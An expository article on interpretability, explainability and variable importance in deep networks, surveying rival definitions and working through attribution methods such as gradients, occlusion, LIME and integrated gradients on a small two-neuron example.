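# Interpretability, explainability and variable importance in deep networks

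## What a deep network computes and what can be asked about it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of many small units. A computer adjusts the numbers in it, often millions of them, until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Such networks recognise images, translate text and estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every number in it, but they usually cannot tell from those numbers why a particular borrower got a particular result.

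In one common usage, a network is interpretable when someone can say why a specific input yields a specific output, and explainable when someone can attribute the output to inputs or parameters (other authors define the terms differently). Variable importance, an older idea from statistics, is a number that measures how much a variable matters in predicting an outcome across a whole population. These three ideas address different questions, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another, even in a network with two inputs.

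### From input to output

The building block is the neuron. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as a function that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ:

neuron(x) = σ(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b)

A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the final layer normally takes a weighted sum with no activation function. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the value a hidden neuron takes for a given input is its activation. Each coordinate of the input is a feature, such as a column of a table, a pixel, or a token (a word or piece of a word). The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

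The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a hundred layers could represent nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into regions. The network is a linear formula inside each region, and the formula changes at the borders, where some neuron switches on or off.

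### Training

Computing an output from an input is called a forward pass. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless. Training requires a loss function and a sample of inputs with known outcomes. The loss function measures how far a prediction is from the known outcome, often as the squared difference. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the sample small.

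Training uses the gradient, a list of derivatives with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight moves slightly. For example, a model with a single weight w = 0.5 and output w·x gives an output of 1 on a training example with x = 2 and y = 2, so the squared loss is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2·(1 − 2)·2 = −4, so a small increase in w reduces the loss. Increasing w by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 takes it to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the loss to 0.04. Training updates all the weights at once in this way and repeats the process many times. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective* (Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran, 2023) describes as noisier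 per step but much faster overall.

We can also differentiate the output with respect to each input feature while holding the weights fixed. This gives the gradient of the output at a given input, which is the starting point for several attribution methods.

Training produces one particular function, f, which is at best a good approximation to the true relation between the features X and the outcome Y. Petersen and Zech make the gap precise by assuming that the sample and all future cases come from one data distribution. A low average loss on the sample is then only evidence of a low expected loss over the distribution, and a network that has memorised its sample has a low sample loss but not a low expected loss. If the loss is squared error, the best possible predictor is the average of Y among all cases with the same X, which is known only in made-up examples.

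*AttributionLab* (2023), a study that tests attribution methods on networks with known workings, warns that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the true labelling process. It reports trained networks that ignored features the labels were designed to depend on. This can happen when, for example, a loan table lists both monthly and annual income, because a network can use either one and ignore the other without losing accuracy.

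### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a bank trains a network to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses an application because the estimate is too high.

The applicant wants to know why the network produced this output for their application. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that lenders in many places have a legal as well as an ethical duty to explain why they denied a particular application. A good answer would describe how the network got from the applicant's figures to its estimate, for instance that it treated the applicant's debt as heavy because their income was low.

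An auditor at the bank may only want to know which inputs or weights the output depends on. A list of scores is enough, such as a large score for debt and a small one for age, even if it leaves out how debt and income interacted. Scores can also be assigned to things other than input features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) allows attribution to input features, training examples or parameters, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar three-way split, with internal components such as single neurons in place of parameters.

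An economist might ask which variables matter for default among borrowers in general. This is a question about people and loans, so the answer should not change when the bank retrains its network. The bank's network may help to answer it, and so might another lender's.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local from global interpretability, and these terms are standard. Local interpretability concerns the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, while global interpretability concerns general patterns. The applicant's question is local and the economist's is global. The auditor's could be either, depending on whether it concerns one refusal or the network's behaviour over all applicants.

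Calling an explanation "global" does not settle whether it describes the network or the world, and the two are easy to confuse. The lending paper's sample explanation for a refused applicant is that all 594 other past applicants whose credit records averaged under 48 months were predicted to default. This covers many people, but it describes the model's predictions, not how many of the 594 failed to repay.

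Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that an attribution's purpose should determine whether it describes the model or the data. For an applicant refused a loan, it should explain the bank's model, because that model produced the decision. In their other example, a biologist is searching for the genes that determine how leukaemia patients respond to a drug, and has no particular interest in the fitted model because many different models could represent the same biology equally well. A gene may still deserve a laboratory test even if the model used a correlated gene instead.

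A variable can matter to a model, and for prediction in the population, even when the obvious causal interpretation is backwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish causal effects from attribution for this reason, and add that most attribution methods have a causal meaning only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

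### A network small enough to work by hand

A loan network is too big to check with a pencil, so it helps to have one that isn't. Let S and D be independent standard normal variables, that is, bell-curve noise with mean 0 and variance 1. S is the signal and D is a disturbance. The two features and the outcome are:

X1 = S + D, X2 = D, Y = S

The construction follows *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In their version, one recording channel picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the distractor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a similar medical example. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between the sexes even though the disease is equally common in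 both. Sex alone then carries no information about who is ill, but subtracting the normal level for each patient's sex makes the marker a better test.

The network has one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons (strictly that makes it shallow, but it has all the parts that matter). Its biases are zero. For the input x1 = 3, x2 = 1, the forward pass goes like this:

| Step | Formula | Value at (3, 1) |
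|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the first hidden neuron | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Activation h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 |
| Sum entering the second hidden neuron | x2 − x1 | −2 |
| Activation h2 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 |
| Output | h1 − h2 | 2 |

The input (3, 1) can only have come from D = 1 and S = 2, so the true Y is 2 and the prediction is exact. It is exact for every other input too, because the output always equals x1 − x2, which is S. The first neuron carries the difference when x1 is larger, and the second carries it when x2 is larger.

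X2 equals D, which is independent of S, so X2 alone gives no information about Y. Whatever its value, the best guess for Y is 0. The network still needs X2, however. Given only X1 = 3, the best guess for Y is 1.5, because S and D are equally plausible sources of the 3. If we also know that X2 = 1, then the disturbance D is 1 and the answer is 2. Statisticians have studied such variables, called suppressors, for decades.

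In this example, the pair (X1, X2) can take any value in the plane, so x1 − x2 is the only continuous function that predicts Y without error. The trained function is the same as this best possible predictor, so bad training cannot explain why two methods later give X2 different scores.

### Why regression coefficients seem to answer everything

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a constant plus the sum of each feature times its coefficient. When a lender uses it to predict default on a loan, everyone seems to get an answer. The applicant can go through the sum term by term, the auditor can see which features have nonzero coefficients, and the economist can treat each coefficient as the strength of a variable's association with default.

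*Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) argues that a coefficient cannot tell a client what was weak in one rejected mortgage application, because it is an average effect over all the cases in the data. This is partly right. A fitted linear model applies the same coefficient to every applicant, so the average does not hide any individual differences in effect within the model. But explaining a rejection also requires the applicant's own figures and a baseline to compare them with. For example, a debt of 20,000 raises the estimate compared with no debt, but may lower it compared with the typical applicant's debt.

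The economist's reading is harder to defend. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. In the two-variable example, a regression of Y on X1 and X2 gives coefficients of exactly 1 and −1, which perfectly describe how the prediction works. But as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) explains, treating these coefficients as importance makes the two variables seem to contribute equally, although X2 carries only the disturbance. So even in a linear model, the coefficients are not a single answer to all three questions.

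A feature in a regression has one coefficient, whereas a feature in a deep network reaches the output along many paths. Even a network that is tiny by current standards, with 20 features and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, has about 22,000 weights and a million paths from each feature to the output. The contribution of a path depends on the product of the weights along it, and is zero unless every ReLU neuron on the path is active for the given input.

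The small network shows this effect if its output is h1 + h2 instead of h1 − h2, so that it computes the absolute difference between x1 and x2. A small increase in x1 then raises the output at (3, 1) and lowers it at (1, 3). These local effects cancel over the whole population, so a global summary such as a linear regression fitted to the network's outputs would give both features a coefficient of zero, even though the output depends only on them.

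Individual weights also lose their plain meaning in a deep network. Nalisnick and colleagues compare two models that classify handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. The first is a logistic regression (the version of linear regression for categories), which has one weight per pixel for each digit. Drawn as a picture, a digit's weights form a rough template of it. This model classifies about 92% of test images correctly, while ordinary layered networks reach about 99%. The second model is a network whose first hidden layer has 112 neurons and nearly 88,000 weights. Pictures of these weights show detectors for small local edges. An edge becomes evidence for a 3 or an 8 only when later layers combine it with other edges, so the first-layer weights can't be read the way the templates can. Linear models can be hard to read too. Lipton argues that one with enough features can be less transparent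 than a compact network, and the two-neuron network above is easier to follow than a regression with ten thousand columns.

Petersen and Zech remark that different weights, and even different architectures, can produce exactly the same function. In the original small network, for example, multiplying both weights going into h1 by 10 and dividing the weight coming out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(10z) is 10 times ReLU(z). Someone who judged hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights would therefore rate h1 and h2 as equally strong in the original network, but h1 as ten times stronger in the rescaled one.

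## Definitions of interpretability and explainability

In one pair of definitions, interpretability means being able to tell why a particular input gave a particular output, and explainability means being able to attribute the output to inputs or parameters. The applicant wants the first from the bank's network, while the auditor may be content with the second. Other researchers define the words differently, and some swap their meanings, so anyone who reads that a network is "interpretable" has to find out which definition the writer is using.

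### Where the wording comes from

The "why" half of this definition comes almost word for word from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). *Explaining Explanations* sorts explanations of deep networks by what they explain. An explanation of processing answers "Why does this particular input lead to that particular ..." The survey compares this to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of every step the program took. An explanation of representation describes what information the network holds in its layers and neurons, much like a description of a program's data structures. A third group consists of networks designed to be easier to explain.

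However, Gilpin and colleagues treat attribution as one way of answering the "why" question, whereas the opening definition treats the two as separate achievements. They list heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its score, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to score the inputs, under explanations of processing. They don't use the "why" question to define interpretability or define explainability as attribution. Whether attribution and answering "why" are separate depends on what an answer to "why" has to contain.

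Gilpin and colleagues distinguish interpretability from completeness. They define interpretability as the goal of describing a system's internals in a way that people can understand. Success depends on the reader, because the description has to be simple enough for that person and use vocabulary they understand. Completeness is the goal of describing the system accurately, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. Attribution researchers use "completeness" for scores that add up to a total, so "descriptive accuracy", a term from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), is less confusing.

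The two goals, accuracy and ease of understanding, often conflict. A list of every weight and operation in a network describes it with perfect accuracy but is hard to understand. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on each image. A note that the network relied on the animal's ears is easy to understand, but it is little help in predicting what the network will do with the next image. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by the whole range of trade-offs it offers, from simple to detailed descriptions. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to gain people's trust if those people cannot understand its limitations.

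Under one definition, explainability requires more than interpretability. An explainable model must be understandable and open to audit, and people must be able to get relevant answers to their questions about it. Explainable models are therefore interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true.

### Rival definitions

*Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) defines an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a decision for a given example. Each feature may have a score for how much it contributed. The attribution half of the opening definition is closest to this definition of an explanation.

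For a network that recognises boats, a computer can search for the image that makes the "boat" neuron respond most strongly. That image is an interpretation of what the network has learned to classify as a boat. An explanation is the set of pixels that counted as evidence in one photograph. Montavon and colleagues add that they are not trying to clarify the network's inner workings, so their definition excludes scores for parameters.

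Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. This definition depends heavily on what "explain" means. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, say that it lacks mathematical rigour, but they doubt that an all-purpose definition is feasible or even necessary, since so much depends on the application and the audience. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, try to make the definition more precise by describing what an explanation should be. Ideally, it is a set of if-then rules, or something a person could turn into rules, and its terms come from knowledge of the task (for example, patches of an image instead of single pixels). They use interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

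Lipton divides interpretability into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, as with the two-neuron network, whose forward pass took five lines. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training reaches a unique solution. Post hoc explanations, which include heatmaps, written justifications and similar past cases, come after training and can be useful even if they reveal nothing about how the model works.

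Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience has chosen. The extraction can fail because the model fits the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or because the interpretation misdescribes what the model learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. Their definition suits the economist better than the applicant. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (2019) has a similar emphasis and treats ranking features by their contribution to predictive accuracy as a way to achieve "global interpretability".

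### Rudin's argument for readable models

According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes the two terms differently. Interpretable machine learning means designing models that people can understand as they stand. Explainable machine learning means explaining black boxes afterwards, where a black box is a model that people cannot understand or that a company keeps secret. Leblanc (2023) builds on this distinction in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, defining a model as interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand its decision process by considering the model alone, and explainability as methods for presenting information that would otherwise stay hidden.

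Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes. One argument is that if an explanation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the explanation to make the predictions. For example, "subtract x2 from x1" explains the two-neuron network perfectly, so the bank could use the subtraction instead of the network. If an explanation does not match the black box completely, it is wrong about some cases, and a person who has only the explanation cannot tell which ones.

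The dilemma is weaker for explanations that cover only part of the input space. For example, one variant of the small network computes the absolute difference between x1 and x2. Wherever x1 is larger, its output is exactly x1 − x2. That explanation is completely faithful within its region, but it cannot replace the network, which computes x2 − x1 when x2 is larger. So an explanation can be both correct and useful if it comes with a statement of where it applies. In a large network, working out where it applies may be the hard part.

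Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models have to be less accurate. The evidence seems to depend on the kind of data. For tabular data, Marcinkevičs and Vogt report a case study on pneumonia risk in which a readable model performed on par with black boxes. The model was a sum of one curve per feature plus terms for pairs of features. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, points out that the researchers could remove this model's misleading asthma pattern before deployment. On images of handwritten digits, however, the readable templates of logistic regression were clearly less accurate than layered networks, although logistic regression is not the best readable model one could try.

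Leblanc accepts much of this but argues that readable models need explanations too. Reading a model does not reveal which training examples shaped it most, or how an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Leblanc also uses Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who understands the line fully still can't tell from it which dataset produced it. Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs, in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, likewise reject the idea that the two kinds of technique are alternatives, or that either field is a subset of the other.

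### Where the words change places

Standards bodies have not settled on definitions of the two terms. In a draft taxonomy of AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) used explainability for whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability for whether they can base a meaningful decision on its output. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic but keeps a similar distinction. Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. The current international text is the technical specification TS 6254, which ISO (2025) published with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its title contains both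 terms, but its summary describes the goal as meeting people's "explainability objectives" for a system's behaviours, outputs and results.

*Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for industry, reverses NIST's usage, so that interpretability is about how the model functions internally and explainability is about why it made a particular decision. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability to mean understanding a model's structure and explainability to mean connecting that structure to existing knowledge in physics. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant has, because the form of the equation stays the same.

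| What is at issue | Who calls it interpretability | Who calls it explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works inside | *Transparent AI*, Gambhir and colleagues, Leblanc | NIST |
| Why it gave a particular output | The opening definition, NIST | Gilpin and colleagues, *Transparent AI* |
| What the model or its output means in its field of use | NIST | Gambhir and colleagues |

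There is also no agreement on how the two terms are logically related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, explainable models are interpretable but not always the reverse, or the terms mean the same thing. The first two overlap, since both imply that an explainable model is interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues hold that explainable models without any interpretability generally do not exist, because scientists have to understand some part of a model before they can relate it to physics. Gilpin and colleagues define the terms differently but also treat explainability as the stronger property.

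Practitioners also disagree on the definitions. In 15 interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 participants considered "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable, while 10 tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals.

### What an answer to "why" must contain

If an attribution already answers the "why" question, as Gilpin and colleagues' scheme implies, then the two terms distinguished in the opening definition mean the same thing. Philosophers and psychologists have studied "why" questions for much longer than computer scientists have, and Tim Miller reviewed their work for an AI audience in 2019. In a passage that Leblanc quotes, Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

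One of the main findings in Miller's review is that people who ask "why" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. For example, the original small network outputs 2 at (3, 1). If the question is why the output is 2 rather than 3, as it is at (3, 0), then x2 accounts for the whole difference, because only x2 differs between the two inputs. If the question is why it is 2 rather than 0, as it is at (1, 1), then x1 accounts for the whole difference. Both answers are right, so "Why 2?" is an incomplete question until someone supplies the alternative. Attribution methods need a baseline (a reference input to compare with) for the same reason.

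An applicant refused a loan may ask why the bank turned them down but approved a neighbour with the same income, or why it didn't offer them a smaller loan instead. An answer to one question may be useless for the other.

An explanation must also name a cause. On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided the intervention does not affect the second by some other route. A good explanation then lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expects good explanations to support counterfactual reasoning. Networks are convenient to study this way because anyone with access can change an input and run the network again.

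We still have to specify what we are changing. If we set x2 to 0 and keep x1 at 3, the output rises from 2 to 3, so x2 is a cause of the network's output. If we instead remove the disturbance itself, D goes from 1 to 0. Both features contain D, so the input becomes (2, 0) and the output is still 2. The feature X2 therefore affects the output, but the disturbance it measures does not. An applicant who asks "what if I had less debt?" could likewise mean changing only the number in the debt column, or actually owing less, which would probably alter several other columns as well.

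Causes can also mask each other. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has high debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Changing only one would not change the decision, but it would be wrong to tell the applicant that neither mattered. The test therefore has to allow for changing several factors at once.

Finally, the answer has to be short. Any event has far more causes than people want to hear, and Miller found that they select one or two. The choice depends on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though all four should be consistent.

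Brevity differs from the other two requirements. A reply that names no cause does not answer a "why" question, whereas one that is too long may be correct but useless to this reader. Brevity also carries a risk. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that people are biased towards simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on people's ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

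### Hard cases

A full execution trace contains every cause of an output inside the network, but it fails two definitions of interpretability. It fails Lipton's test of simulatability because it is too long. Reading ResNet's trace for a single image at one operation per second would take more than 300 years. It also fails the definition of Zhang and colleagues, who count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable even though it may overwhelm a developer. Source code has names and functions that mean something to programmers, while a network's trace is mostly multiplications of unnamed numbers. Even with a short trace, we need to compare it with another input to learn which facts mattered. For example, the five lines for (3, 1) include the fact that h2 was 0, but we can't tell whether that mattered from those lines alone.

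Zhang and colleagues call a linear model with a million coefficients interpretable as long as its inputs are, whereas Lipton would deny that anyone can simulate it. Contrastive questions about such a model can be easier to answer. If two applicants differ in three columns, the difference between their scores is exactly the sum of three terms, and the other 999,997 coefficients are irrelevant. If they differ slightly in every column, there may be no short answer. Although the model as a whole is unreadable, many "why" questions about it have brief and exact answers. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because the effects of three changes can depend on each other and on every other column.

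Heatmaps are explanations by Montavon and colleagues' definition. Rudin and co-authors object that a heatmap is like an estate agent who says that the roof and backyard determined the price of a house but doesn't explain how (quoted in Leblanc). Zhang and colleagues take the middle position that a heatmap is an implicit explanation, which the viewer has to complete.

The two small networks support the objection. At (3, 1), the network that computes x1 − x2 and the one that computes the absolute difference have the same output and the same gradient, so a heatmap based on these is the same for both. If x1 is an applicant's debt, x2 is their income, and a high output means refusal, then raising x2 from 1 to 6 lowers the first network's output to −3 and raises the second's to 3. The same heatmap is therefore compatible with opposite advice about raising income to 6. Researchers study circuits,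 which are groups of internal units that jointly carry out a step of the computation, to explain how a network computes its output, which the heatmap doesn't show.

A short rule can fail in the opposite way, by giving the wrong mechanism. For the absolute-difference network, "The output is twice x2" is brief, easy to understand and correct at (3, 1), but it implies that raising x2 would raise the output, when it would lower it. Endless rules fit a single input, an extreme case of Nguyen's point that several plausible explanations may account for the same behaviour. Gilpin and colleagues' standard of descriptive accuracy correctly counts against this rule, which gives the wrong output for almost every other input. "The output is x1 − x2 whenever x1 is larger" is also a local rule, but it states its range and is correct throughout it.

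### Distinctions that survive

Much of the disagreement goes away if writers name the property they mean. There is a real difference between a model that people can read directly and one that needs a separate account, whatever Rudin's readers call the two. There is also a real difference between an accurate description and an understandable one, as the execution trace and the short rule show. But whether interpretability or explainability is the more demanding notion depends entirely on the definitions. Gilpin and colleagues define explainability as the more demanding one, while under the opening definition a heatmap can satisfy it without answering the "why" question.

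The distinction in the opening definition holds up better than its origins suggest. The heatmap case shows that someone can have an attribution without knowing why the network behaves as it does. Someone can also understand a network fully and still have no unique attribution for its output. For example, we know everything about the network that computes the absolute difference, and can answer any "what if" question about it. Suppose we divide its output of 2 at (3, 1) between the two features, starting from a baseline of (0, 0). If we change x1 first, the output goes from 0 to 3, and changing x2 then lowers it to 2, so x2 contributed −1. If we change x2 first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and changing x1 then raises it to 2, so x2 contributed +1. Even the sign of x2's score depends on the order in which we change the features, and the mechanism does not determine that order.

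## Attributing an output to inputs: gradients, baselines and Shapley values

An attribution is a list of scores that divides responsibility for one output among the features. In the absolute-difference network, x2's score depended on which feature we changed first. Attribution methods avoid this problem by adopting a convention. Some average over all orders, some change every feature at once, and some use only very small changes.

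### Sensitivity

Suppose a bank makes an estimate about an applicant whose debt is 20,000. The estimate's sensitivity to debt is how much it would change if the debt were slightly higher, while the debt's contribution is how much of the estimate it accounts for. In a linear model, the sensitivity to a feature is its coefficient, and the feature's contribution is that coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and a comparison value. If the applicant's debt equals the comparison value, it contributes nothing, however sensitive the estimate is to debt.

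The gradient of the output f has one entry, ∂f/∂x_i, for each feature, which measures how sensitive f is to that feature. The small network computes x1 − x2, so its gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1). A single backward pass computes every entry, which makes the gradient one of the fastest methods. On images, researchers often plot the size of each entry as a heatmap called a saliency map.

These scores do not divide up the output, since 1 and −1 add up to 0 and the output is 2. The gradient can also miss a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise. This is called saturation. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies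 of the input, makes heatmaps less speckled, but it doesn't help if all the copies land on the flat part.

### Gradient times input, occlusion and LIME

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each gradient entry by the feature's value:

score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

At (3, 1) this gives 3 × 1 = 3 for x1 and 1 × (−1) = −1 for x2. The justification is a first-order Taylor approximation, f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, so the method compares the input with an all-zero input even if the user did not choose that baseline.

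Here the scores add up to the output exactly. Sarpong and Commey list this property as holding only for linear models, but it also holds for ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the output changes at a constant rate along the line from zero to the input and the approximation is exact. The absolute-difference network is not linear, but its scores at (3, 1) are also 3 and −1, and its output is also 2. If a network has biases, the scores can fail to add up to the output. In the saturated network above, gradient times input is 0 at x = 2, although the output is 1.

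The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data were prepared. If a bank feeds in raw figures, the baseline is an applicant with no debt, no income and an age of zero. Subtracting the average from every column first makes the baseline the average applicant. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out the same problem in the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that researchers use as a toy model of chaotic weather. The system never visits the all-zero state in its raw coordinates.

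Higgs and colleagues also trained a network that forecasts this system almost perfectly and compared attribution methods at 500 points. The gradient was almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and closely related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). When they ignored the signs, the correlation was still at most 0.35. Sensitivity is therefore a poor substitute for contribution, even in a network this accurate.

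Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records how much the output falls. With 0 as the reference, replacing x1 takes the output from 2 to −1, so x1 scores 3. Replacing x2 takes it from 2 to 3, so x2 scores −1. On images, researchers usually slide a blank patch across the picture. Occlusion scores need not add up to the total change in output when all features are replaced. For the absolute-difference network, they are 1 and −1, which add up to 0 rather than 2. Occlusion also misses causes when either one alone would produce the same output. If high debt and a recent default would each lead to a refusal, both score zero for an applicant who has both.

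LIME fits a linear model around one input. It makes many copies of the input with random features masked, runs the network on each, and fits a regression that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the scores. If LIME masks with zeros and fits an ordinary regression, it also gives 3 and −1 here. Occlusion and LIME work on any model without access to its internals. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) call such methods model-agnostic in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*. An outside auditor could use either method if the bank agreed to run the auditor's test cases.

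### Integrated gradients

Saturation causes trouble because the gradient describes the network only at the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. When α increases by a small step dα, feature i moves by (x_i − x′_i)dα, which changes the output by that amount times the derivative with respect to feature i. Adding these changes over all steps gives the feature's score, and adding the scores of all features gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′). In the saturated network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in output.

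In practice, a computer takes the gradient at a finite number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The scores also helped them find faults in networks. One question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

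For the small network at (3, 1), the line from (0, 0) consists of the points (3α, α). Since x1 is larger than x2 along this line, the gradient is (1, −1) throughout, and the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × (−1) = −1. The line from (1, 1) consists of the points (1 + 2α, 1). The gradient is the same, but x1 changes by 2 and x2 doesn't change, so the scores are 2 and 0.

Both baselines have an output of 0, so both sets of scores add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. This doesn't favour either baseline, because every baseline of the form (c, c) has an output of 0 and a signal S of 0, and only the disturbance D differs. The scores are 3 − c for x1 and c − 1 for x2, so both features score +1 when the baseline is (2, 2). Because the network subtracts x2, x2 has a negative score when it is above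 its baseline value and a positive score when it is below.

Despite that positive score, raising x2 slightly would lower the output, since the gradient is still −1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about what we can't infer from such scores, which a later section discusses.

### What the axioms rule out

It is hard to test attributions, because nobody knows the right scores for a large network. Researchers have therefore proposed axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, and asked which methods satisfy them. Four are especially common:

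- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. This rules out the plain gradient and, as the absolute-difference network shows, occlusion.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This rules out saliency maps that use the size of the gradient. A network and its negative add up to a network that always outputs zero, but the sizes of their gradients don't cancel.
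- Symmetry: two features that the network treats interchangeably, and that have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores. This rules out changing the features in one fixed order. If a network computes x1 · x2 and we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing x1 first, then x2 gets all the credit.
- Ignoring unused inputs (often called "dummy"): a feature that never affects the output scores zero. This rules out one kind of Shapley value, as we will see.

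Sundararajan and colleagues add implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. Layer-wise relevance propagation can violate it, because its scores depend on how the network implements the function.

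By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the unused-input axiom must add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, which is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

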